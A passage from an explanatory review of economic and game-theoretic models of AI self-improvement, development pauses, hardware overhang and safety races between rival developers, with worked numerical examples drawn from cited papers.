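where k sets the pace and r measures how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. At r = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total. Capability then heads for a vertical asymptote, a date before which it passes every finite level. Starting from A = 1, that date is 1/(k × (r − 1)) years away. With initial growth of 50% a year and r = 1.2, it is ten years away.

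Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some factor missing from the equation must become dominant before the date of the asymptote.

Recent economic models easily get r above 1. They start from Jones's 1995 growth model, in which progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research, more efficient algorithms also mean more researchers, because the same chips can do more work. The exponent r becomes 1 + λ − β, so an asymptote requires only that λ be larger than β.

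Ord thinks this makes the asymptote look too easy to reach, partly because the form of the equation allows nothing between exponential growth and an asymptote. If dA/dt = A × log A, for example, capability eventually outgrows every exponential but does not become infinite in finite time. Few formulas behave this way, and Ord says such cases would hardly matter if the feedback were instantaneous.

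### Generation time

Feedback takes time, because a system has to exist before it can help to build its successor. Ord calls the time needed for one trip round the loop the generation time, and writes the process as a series of steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)), where step n takes T(n) years.

Suppose that f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. In the continuous version, with time in years, capability becomes infinite after one year. If every trip round the loop takes a year, capability is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. That growth is extremely fast, but capability is finite at every date, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

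An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many trips round the loop in a finite time, so the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. The improvements must also add up to more than any finite amount, which they do even if each one is the same size.

Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AIs that do research double the speed of computers, which doubles their own speed and halves the time they need for the next doubling. The table compares this sequence with one in which every doubling takes two years, and with one in which the doubling time stops falling at three months.

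| Doublings | Speed | Every loop takes two years | Each loop takes half as long as the last | Halving stops at three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | Year 2 | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 2 | 4× | Year 4 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 3 | 8× | Year 6 | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
| 5 | 32× | Year 10 | Year 3.9 | Year 4 |
| 10 | 1,024× | Year 20 | Just before year 4 | Year 5.25 |
| 20 | about a million× | Year 40 | Just before year 4 | Year 7.75 |

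Ord thinks the pattern in the last column is the most plausible. Some improvement loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, but they improve only a small part of the system. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He expects growth to accelerate while machines replace people in the loop, then become exponential at a much faster rate once the generation time can't fall any further, and finally level off.

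This is only mildly reassuring, because a loop that doubles capability every three months multiplies it by 16 in a year. Ord adds that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

The AI Futures Project proposes banning the use of models less than nine months old for AI research. This would directly set a minimum generation time, because each pass through the loop would take at least nine months.

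### What a three-month pause postpones

In Solomonoff's sequence, a three-month pause postpones an eighth of a doubling during the first loop, and a whole doubling once the loop takes three months.

Gan's 18-month scenario is more complete because it includes continued growth in computing power. The figures below follow from his equation for capability if the lab goes back to using half its computing power for capability research after the pause.

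| Start of the three-month pause | Capability held back during the pause | Delay in reaching the final level |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 4% of the scale | 1.1 months |
| Month 9 | 12% | 1.8 months |
| Month 15 | 51% | 2.6 months |

The middle column exaggerates the advantage of a late pause. An early pause also delays everything that follows, including the rapid progress at the end. If computing power did not grow during the pause, the final level would arrive three months late in all three cases. The figures in the last column differ because a lab that pauses early has longer to make up lost time with its extra chips.

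Gan's equation also leaves out generation time, the time needed to train one system before it can help train the next. If the equation continued past the end of the scale, capability would become infinite in month 19.2, five weeks after the scenario ends. The upper half of the scale takes about three months, which is roughly how long a single large training run can take, according to Chan and colleagues. If each system needs a run that long, the real sprint would be slower, and the gap between an early and a late pause would be smaller.

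### Whether the loop can sustain itself

How much of this applies now depends on how strong the feedback is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate in September. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. It would if

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from better algorithms) > 1.

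The return to research is about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which gives a value of 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

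The estimated actual gain is about 9% per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the index rose by 16 points between early 2025 and Opus 4.8, so the gain per point is ln(4)/16, or 0.087. Multiplying the three terms then gives about 0.56. Feedback that strong can't keep progress accelerating by itself, but if it lasted, algorithmic progress would still be more than twice as fast as it would be with growing staff and hardware alone.

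Small changes to the inputs can reverse the conclusion. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth more than 17%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be worth only about 4% a point. In a note published by METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

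It is clearer that AI is getting better at research than how good it is now. In tests that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI cannot yet design and build its own successor without people, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that repetition and friction will grow as companies add more AI researchers, which would keep progress closer to linear.

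According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplification. A government that waits for clear signs of acceleration before ordering a pause might therefore act after self-amplification has begun. Ord adds that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote, since the returns may change later. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

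### The overhang

A common objection to pausing is that chips would keep getting better and more numerous and researchers would keep finding better algorithms, so development would advance rapidly as soon as the pause ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, again assumes that computing power quadruples in a year, even during a pause, and that research speed rises with its square root. A lab that pauses for a year and then returns to its usual research share therefore starts again at twice its old speed:

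√4 = 2.

In his scenario, a year-long pause at the start would shorten the takeoff that follows from 18 months to about 11. AI would reach the final level in month 23 instead of month 18, a delay of only about five months. It would cross the upper half of the capability scale, where most of the danger lies, in 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

This makes the pause less useful, but not harmful. The forum post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people who raise the objection often don't make clear whether they mean that a pause is less useful or that it is harmful. In Gan's model, a faster restart even has an advantage, because it shortens exposure to state risk.

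The pause is harmful only if speed itself is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ζ measures how dangerous it is. Suppose the 50% in the running example is entirely transition risk, a one-year pause for safety work lowers it to 45%, and development then runs twice as fast throughout. If ζ = 1, the risk stays at 45%. If ζ = 2, it rises to 70%. A two-year pause would raise it to 87%, because the second year doubles the speed of later development again while safety work removes only another tenth of the risk. With ζ = 2, a one-year pause lowers the risk only if development afterwards is less than 16% faster than it would have been without the pause. The strong form of the overhang argument therefore depends on the value of ζ, which these models assume rather than measure.

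History offers little support for the idea that a technology catches up with its old trend after a halt. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for such cases and found no clear one, though land speed records caught up partially and briefly. This is weak evidence about AI, since few technologies have stopped while their main input kept getting cheaper as quickly as AI's does.

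### Limiting research or limiting chips

An overhang speeds up development only if labs are allowed to use it. As in "learn, then replay", a lab that has paused for a year needs only one-eighth of its computing power to follow the old schedule. A government that capped capability research at that share would get the full 12 months of delay instead of five.

The cap has to stay in place until the takeoff ends. If the government lifted it halfway through, research speed would double at once. A longer pause also requires a tighter cap. At the same growth rate, computing power would rise about a thousandfold over five years, and the lab could use only one part in 2,048 for capability research. Inspectors would have to be sure that the lab wasn't secretly using any of the rest for research, and the temptation to cheat would be much greater than after a one-year pause.

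The alternative is to stop the chips from accumulating. In the discussion of the overhang post, its author expects a pause to reduce investment in better hardware, which would shrink the overhang without any further rule. Others reply that chips have many uses besides training the most advanced models, and that a real pause would also have to cover hardware and basic research on learning algorithms. A drop in investment is plausible, but companies could still earn money from existing AI models during the pause, which would keep them buying chips.

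Limits on hardware work best if better algorithms depend on more computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes this. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. In one illustrative scenario, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives four years later because computing power grows more slowly. The assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone, the case that most worries advocates of a pause.

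*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps that might slow it would be 10 to 100 times lower than the computing power companies used to train leading models in 2025.

Even if researchers keep finding better algorithms, they may be unable to exploit them without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T as

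C = min(A, T) × T.

If A and T start equal and both quadruple during a pause, capability can jump 16-fold afterwards. If T stays fixed, better algorithms add nothing once A reaches T. A freeze on chips would then also remove the overhang in algorithms.

When the feedback loop is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, algorithmic progress gradually slows if the number of chips and researchers stops growing. Above the threshold, progress keeps accelerating on existing chips, at least until another bottleneck appears, so a government would have to restrict the research itself to pause it.

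## Races in which each developer makes one irreversible choice

Most of the models covered so far have a single planner or regulator. In the simplest models with rival developers, each developer chooses once how careful to be or when to launch. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game, it can't revise that choice when a rival speeds up or slows down.

### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which precautions slow a team down. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

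c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hits every team.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

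The larger µ is, the less a team gains from dropping precautions, relative to the range of capability. Dropping all precautions improves a team's score as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top when µ = 1, but only a quarter as much when µ = 4.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. The stronger team can set its safety at 0.2 and still win, because its score is then 0.6, the most its rival can reach by taking no precautions. If it were any more careful, the rival could overtake it. The stronger team therefore wins with an AI that has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

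With enmity of 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety level at 0.4 and still win. The rival could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the rival has no reason to make that cut. In general, the leader's safety is its capability advantage divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible capabilities at µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 67% when enmity is 1 and 42% when it is 0.5.

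Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know less. A team that knows only its own capability chooses

s = c / (e(n − 1) + 1),

so with two teams and enmity of 1 it sets its safety at half its capability. A team that doesn't know even its own capability chooses µ/(en). At that level, the extra chance of beating a rival by cutting safety slightly is worth exactly as much as the extra risk the team would run if it was going to win anyway. Both formulas have a maximum of 1.

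The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when enmity is 1.

| Teams | µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. In the first and last columns, this holds for any values of µ and e, except where teams already take full precautions. In the middle column, more teams can make the race safer when capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, so a risky team wins only if every team is weak, which is less likely with more teams. With enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

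### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and µ = 2, teams that know nothing take full precautions, because cutting corners would improve their chance of winning too little to justify the risk. A team that learns its capability is only 0.5 is unlikely to win with full precautions, so it lowers its safety level to 0.25.

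Learning about the rival can reduce safety further, because a strong team that knows nothing about its rival already takes most precautions and can cut its safety by much more than it can raise it. At µ = 2 and enmity of 1, such a team with a capability of 1.8 sets its safety at 0.9. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.5, it raises its safety by 0.1 to take full precautions, but if it learns that the rival's capability is 1.7, it cuts its safety by 0.8, to 0.1.

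Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in the model, but teams that know everyone's capabilities are sometimes safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 42% when every team knows all capabilities and 56% when each knows only its own. At µ = 2, the chances are 23% and 19% respectively, so knowing all capabilities is more dangerous.

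In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption that developers do not know their own capability, arguing that research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now compare their models with their rivals' on the same tests and know much more, so the last two columns of the table are more relevant today than the first.

### Luck, accidents by losers and limited resources

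In the original model, the team with the highest score wins even if its advantage is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make the outcome partly a matter of luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the model approaches the original one. A lead of 0.2 gives the first state a 55% chance of winning at m = 1 and an 88% chance at m = 10.

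The formula makes disaster less likely in a close race, because states have less reason to cut corners when doing so may not win the race. If two states know they are equally capable and have enmity of 1, then in the original model they drop all precautions and disaster is certain. With luck included, each sets its safety at 2/m, so the chance of disaster is 80% at m = 10, 50% at m = 4 and zero at m = 2 or below.

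Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, but they mostly reverse the earlier result about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are close and cut safety, or that they are far apart and take fewer risks. At m = 10, for instance, a lead of 0.5 in capability lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 58%. Unless the race is highly decisive, the second effect is larger overall, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge.

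They use the race for the atomic bomb as an example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the American government to delay for more calculations. The government pressed on, partly because it feared a German bomb. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information about Germany might have slowed that race, though one example can't show how often this happens.

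In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, the race gets more dangerous as those precautions matter more. Safety becomes a public good, so each side leaves some of the work to the other. The loser is also usually the weaker side, which had more reason to cut corners.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replace the safety score with a budget. Each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. More competitors therefore increase the danger even without the scoring rule in *Racing to the Precipice*.

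Extra resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they can make it safer or more dangerous depending on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend on both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few firms.

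The economists also find that a firm can benefit from a believable promise to go slowly, because its rivals should then go more slowly too. The firm has to commit before its rivals choose. A cautious public project can have a similar effect on private firms.

Dziuda, one of the economists, explains why firms in a large market race even when they expect the race to leave them worse off. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Tan bases his model of launch dates on the same idea.

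### Choosing when to launch

In ordinary investment theory, uncertainty is a reason to wait before doing something irreversible. Suppose a project costs 100 and next year will be worth either 150 or 70, with equal chances. Investing now gains 10 on average, while waiting a year gains 25 on average because the investor can then invest only if the project is worth 150. If the two possible values were 190 and 30, investing now would still gain 10 but waiting would gain 45. Economists call the opportunity to wait a real option, and it becomes more valuable as uncertainty grows.

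But if a rival will take the project this year, waiting gains nothing, and the investor should settle for the 10. As Tan acknowledges, the economist Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that two competitors may still both wait when uncertainty is large enough.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a catastrophe that hits everyone removes the reason to hold back. He first circulated the model in December 2025. Two players, such as the United States and China, can each launch AGI, and the first to do so is the leader. Let π be the probability that the launch is safe, V the value of a safe AGI, D the damage that a failed launch does to each player, I the cost of launching and S the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The leader's and follower's expected payoffs are

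L = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

F = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

The expected damage, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both. A player who compares leading with following can therefore ignore it, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". Leading is better whenever

(1 − 2S) × π × V > I,

however terrible the catastrophe would be. If L is also negative, the players are in what Tan calls the "suicide region", where each would rather launch first than second although launching has a negative expected value.

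He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can hope that nobody will, so the damage counts fully against a first strike. In his AGI race, the player who holds back suffers the same catastrophe when the other side launches.

### A numerical case

Suppose the launch risk is 50% today, as in the running example, a safe AGI is worth 100, launching costs 10, a failed launch does damage of 100 to each player, and the winner takes everything. Then

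L = 50 − 50 − 10 = −10

F = −50.

Each player would rather lose 10 than 50, so both rush. If the damage were 1,000, L would be −460 and F would be −500, so leading would still be better by 40.

Tan compares how valuable AGI must be, at a given level of safety, for different decision-makers to launch it. At a 50% launch risk and damage of 100, rivals launch if AGI is worth more than 20. A single developer with no competitors to fear would expect a loss unless AGI were worth at least 120. A planner who adds up both players' payoffs counts the damage twice and needs 220. Raising the damage to 1,000 leaves the rivals' threshold at 20 and raises the other two to 1,020 and 2,020.

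Holding the value of AGI at 100 turns these thresholds into dates. Safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, as before.

| Launch decision | Date and launch risk, damage of 100 | Date and launch risk, damage of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals, each afraid of being second | Now, 50% | Now, 50% |
| Single developer, break-even | 1 year, 45% | 17 years, 8% |
| Planner, break-even | 5 years, 30% | 23 years, 4% |
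| Planner, best date at a 3% discount rate | 19 years, 7% | 38 years, 1% |

The last row isn't in Tan's paper. His planner's threshold is the point where a launch stops doing harm on average, which comes before the best time to launch. In the first column, the planner breaks even after five years but would gain much more by waiting another fourteen. Tan's comparison therefore understates how prematurely the rivals launch.

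His safety curve also starts at zero, with π = 1 − e^(−λτ) after τ years of research. If λ is 0.105, the running example begins about six and a half years into that research. The rivals would have launched after one year, at a 90% risk.

Faster safety progress helps the planner but not the rivals. If the risk fell by 20% a year, the planner's best launch date in the first column would move from 19 years to 12, while the rivals would still launch at once. Safer AGI even makes each rival more eager to lead, because the leader is more likely to actually receive the prize.

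### Whether a larger catastrophe deters anyone

If a player is certain that the other side is about to launch, the damage cancels out of the comparison between launching and waiting. If the other side might wait, it is also possible that nobody launches. The table gives one player's expected payoff in the numerical case, with the launch risk fixed at 50%. When both launch, each is equally likely to be first.

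| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | −10 | −30 |
| Wait | 0 | −50 |

Each player's best reply is to do what its rival does, so it is an equilibrium for both to launch and also for both to wait. If the damage, D, were below 80, a player would launch even if it knew that the other side would wait forever, so the waiting equilibrium would not exist. The prospect of a large enough catastrophe can therefore deter players from launching in this version of the game.

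Tan discusses a paper by three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, that reaches a similar conclusion. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they study the choice before a race begins, whereas his players are already racing and assume the other side will speed up. His result therefore depends on what each side expects the other to do, as well as on the payoffs.

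As safety improves, waiting becomes harder to sustain. With damage of 100, launching alone becomes worthwhile after about a year. If each player expects the other to launch then, each wants to launch a little earlier, and repeating this reasoning brings the launch back to today. With damage of 1,000, launching alone doesn't become worthwhile for 17 years, but the same reasoning still leads both sides to launch now, at an expected loss of 460 for one and 500 for the other. This reasoning holds only if each side can launch just before the other without giving it any chance to react, which isn't realistic for a project as large as superintelligence.

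The cancellation also fails if the two players aren't equally safe. A player who thinks that its own launch is safer than its rival's has an additional reason to go first, worth

D × (π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees it in statements by Dario Amodei and Elon Musk about why they compete. With damage of 1,000, a ten-point advantage in safety is worth 100, more than the profit from leading. A larger potential catastrophe then speeds up the race. By the same formula, a player who thought its rival ten points safer would prefer to follow, by a margin of 60. The problem arises because each developer believes that it is the safest. If they agreed about who was safest, the others would have a reason to stand aside.

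Small differences in exposure matter as well. If a follower would suffer only half of the 1,000 in damage, following would beat leading by 210. Exact cancellation is a reasonable assumption for human extinction, which leaves nobody better off for having waited, but not for a disaster that mainly harms the country where it starts.

A worse disaster is also a less likely one in *Racing to the Precipice*, because teams in that model choose how safe to be and have more reason to be careful. If a player values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −100, its enmity is 0.5, because a rival's success is halfway between the other two outcomes. If a disaster is worth −1,000, enmity falls to about 0.09. With two teams, µ = 1 and full information, this lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 9%. Tan's players can choose only who launches, and the level of safety is the same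 for both.

He predicts that "warning shots", meaning serious accidents short of extinction, won't stop the race, because they raise estimates of D, which cancels. But a bad accident could also convince people that AI is much less safe than they thought, which would lower their estimates of π, and π does not cancel. If players in the numerical case came to believe that a launch had only a 5% chance of succeeding, the expected prize would be 5, less than the cost of launching, and neither would want to lead.

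### Pauses, liability and shared prizes

Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a good objection when launching alone is profitable, because each side would then want to break the agreement even if it trusted the other to keep it. But in the payoff table above, whether each side races or waits depends entirely on what it expects the other to do. If each side believed the other would keep a pause, neither would gain by breaking it, even though the payoffs would be unchanged.

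Such a pause might still fail. Each side has to be confident that the other isn't secretly preparing to launch, and the agreement becomes harder to keep as safety improves and launching becomes attractive. An agreement can also change the payoffs if it includes inspections and penalties, as some proposed moratoriums do. Tan's argument therefore applies only to a promise to stop without such measures, and only in some cases.

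As one remedy, Tan proposes liability that falls on the leader alone, so that it doesn't cancel out. The leader would put up money in advance and lose it by launching without an independent safety certificate. In his formula, a liability of 2D makes the rivals' threshold equal to the planner's, because the leader then accounts for the damage to both sides. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller amounts would still narrow the gap between the two thresholds.

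In the formula, the leader loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, but under the proposal, the leader loses it for any uncertified launch. Because that loss is certain, the deposit can be smaller. At a 50% launch risk, forfeiting D would deter an uncertified launch as well as a 50% chance of losing 2D. With damage of 100, the deposit would be 100 instead of 200, about the value of the AGI itself.

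His other remedy is to share the prize. In the numerical case, a player is indifferent between leading and following if the follower gets 40% of the value. The players' threshold matches the planner's when the follower gets about 45%, and an equal split removes the advantage of leading. Companies that sell similar AI models to the same customers may be closer to sharing a prize than to a contest with one winner. Tan's assumption that the follower gets almost nothing depends on superintelligence giving its first owner lasting control over everyone else.

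That assumption also creates a problem for his remedy. A "windfall clause" would oblige the winner to share its gains, but a winner with that much control could ignore the treaty. The clause is easiest to enforce when the winner isn't dominant, but in that case the race is less dangerous to begin with.

Tan proposes combining prize-sharing with monitoring. If inspectors can show that a rival is years from being able to launch, the leader can stop worrying about being second and wait until a launch is worthwhile. If they show that the rival is nearly ready, the leader may rush. As in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, information helps when the players are far apart and can do harm when they are close.

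### When waiting brings knowledge

Players in *Racing to the Precipice* can't wait at all, and Tan compares the payoffs of leading and following only at the moment of launch. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), two states decide in every period whether to launch or keep learning, though a launch is still final. Knowledge grows randomly, so the state that is behind may catch up or take the lead. A state can launch the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster for both states.

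Whether a close race is more dangerous depends on enmity and on how far behind the weaker state is. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, it uses a risky version only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, it is willing to cut corners while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is slightly behind and can win only by cheating. Runners far behind give up, and those level with the leader have a fair chance without cheating.

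An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were paid to choose between safe development and faster but unsafe development. They often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%. But they played many rounds, and the risk fell only on the player who took it. They also weren't deciding for a state or facing a real catastrophe, so the numbers can't be applied to AI policy.

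Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. Suppose a state would use a weak version with a 10% risk because a stronger version's 40% risk is too high. If researchers reduce the stronger version's risk to 25% and the state then switches to it, the total risk rises from 10% to 25%. If they had reduced it to 5%, the total risk would have fallen. Binder's example, in which a safety technique leads a selfish government to launch, works the same way.

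This effect, called risk compensation, stops once the technology is safe enough, and it stops sooner when enmity is high. A smaller safety improvement is enough to make bitter rivals use the riskier version, and once they are using it, further safety work only lowers the risk. Higher enmity never lowers the risk in the model. This agrees with *Racing to the Precipice*, where reducing enmity, for example by building trust or merging projects, also makes the race safer.

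Waiting can have value even in a race if the follower learns from the leader. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early, but some firms hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, and too few enter the market. A rush is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. A company can learn from a competitor's faulty chatbot but not from a launch that kills everyone. Tan's claim that waiting is worthless is therefore much more plausible for the final step to superintelligence than for earlier systems.

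## Rival firms that can slow down and respond to each other

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic asked AI companies to slow down together, arguing that capabilities were improving too fast for safety work to keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Twelve days later Fudenberg and Koh completed a paper on whether companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms can each change speed at any moment and see what the other is doing, unlike the developers in one-shot races. A firm that speeds up therefore has to expect a response.

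### How the game works

A firm's capability, A, is the total of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit and a year of pausing adds nothing. The safety threshold, which roughly represents the state of alignment research, rises by g units a year, where g is between zero and one. At g = 0.5, the threshold takes two years to rise as much as capability does in one year of racing. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and would permanently end both firms' profits.

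Until then, firm 1 earns a yearly profit of

e^(αA₁ − βA₂).

Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at the smaller rate β. Both firms therefore earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. The racing strategy is to develop at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level on the threshold both develop at speed g and stay on it. If they are level but somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races until it draws level, while the leader gives up its lead by stopping at whatever distance above the threshold suits it best and waiting.

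### What pacing is worth

Suppose the firms are level on the threshold, and let r be the discount rate. If they pace forever, profits grow at g(α − β) a year without any risk. The value to each firm, in years of current profit, is

pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the full α − β, but the firms face a hazard of λ a year, which reduces the value of later profits just as extra discounting would:

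racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the yearly growth that the firms give up by pacing. Restraint is worthwhile only if the danger is at least that large.

For example, let r = 0.10, α − β = 0.06 and g = 0.5. Profits then grow by 6% a year if both firms race and by 3% if both pace. Pacing is worth 1/0.07 ≈ 14.3 years of current profit, and the break-even hazard is 0.03. These values are illustrative, not estimates for real companies.

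| Yearly hazard of racing | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Chance of disaster within 20 years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 14.3 | 18% |
| 3% | 14.3 | 14.3 | 45% |
| 4% | 12.5 | 14.3 | 55% |
| 6% | 10 | 14.3 | 70% |

Even if the risk of disaster is only 1% a year, a race that never stops eventually ends in disaster. The firms still prefer racing to a safe path because, at a 10% discount rate, they care little about profits several decades away.

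The hazard may also rise as the leader gets further above the threshold. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

### Why a shared preference isn't enough

At a hazard of 4%, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but that alone doesn't make pacing an equilibrium. Suppose α = 0.10 and β = 0.04, and each firm must choose one speed and keep it forever. The table gives one firm's value.

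| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Always pace | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| Always race | 16.7 | 12.5 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 12.5 instead of the 14.3 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

Firms that can watch and respond to each other can escape the dilemma. A firm that speeds up gets 16.7 only if its rival keeps pacing. If the rival starts racing at once, the first firm gets about 12.5, which is less than it would have got by continuing to pace.

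The main theorem in Fudenberg and Koh divides the effective hazard into three ranges:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), or 3% in the example, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, or 5%, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 5%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Pacing fails at low hazards because a rival can't threaten a firm with anything worse than a joint race. If the firm races, its rival can't overtake it, so the firm faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much.

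In the middle range, where the hazard is between 3% and 5%, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A firm that slows down loses profit at rate α for every unit of capability it gives up, but if its rival slows down too, it gets β back because it faces a weaker competitor. The danger is large enough to justify slowing down with the rival, but not alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with other numbers, in which a firm on the threshold is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader waits for the rival to catch up and then races, its value is about 1.5% lower than if it races from the start, because the safe period is too short to make up for the lost lead.

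Above 5%, the leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does. Tan's players couldn't reduce the danger by waiting, because the other side would launch anyway. In this model, the danger comes from whichever firm is ahead, so a leader that stays on the threshold keeps both firms safe until the other passes it. The theorem compares only these two strategies, though, and doesn't show that every equilibrium above 5% is safe.

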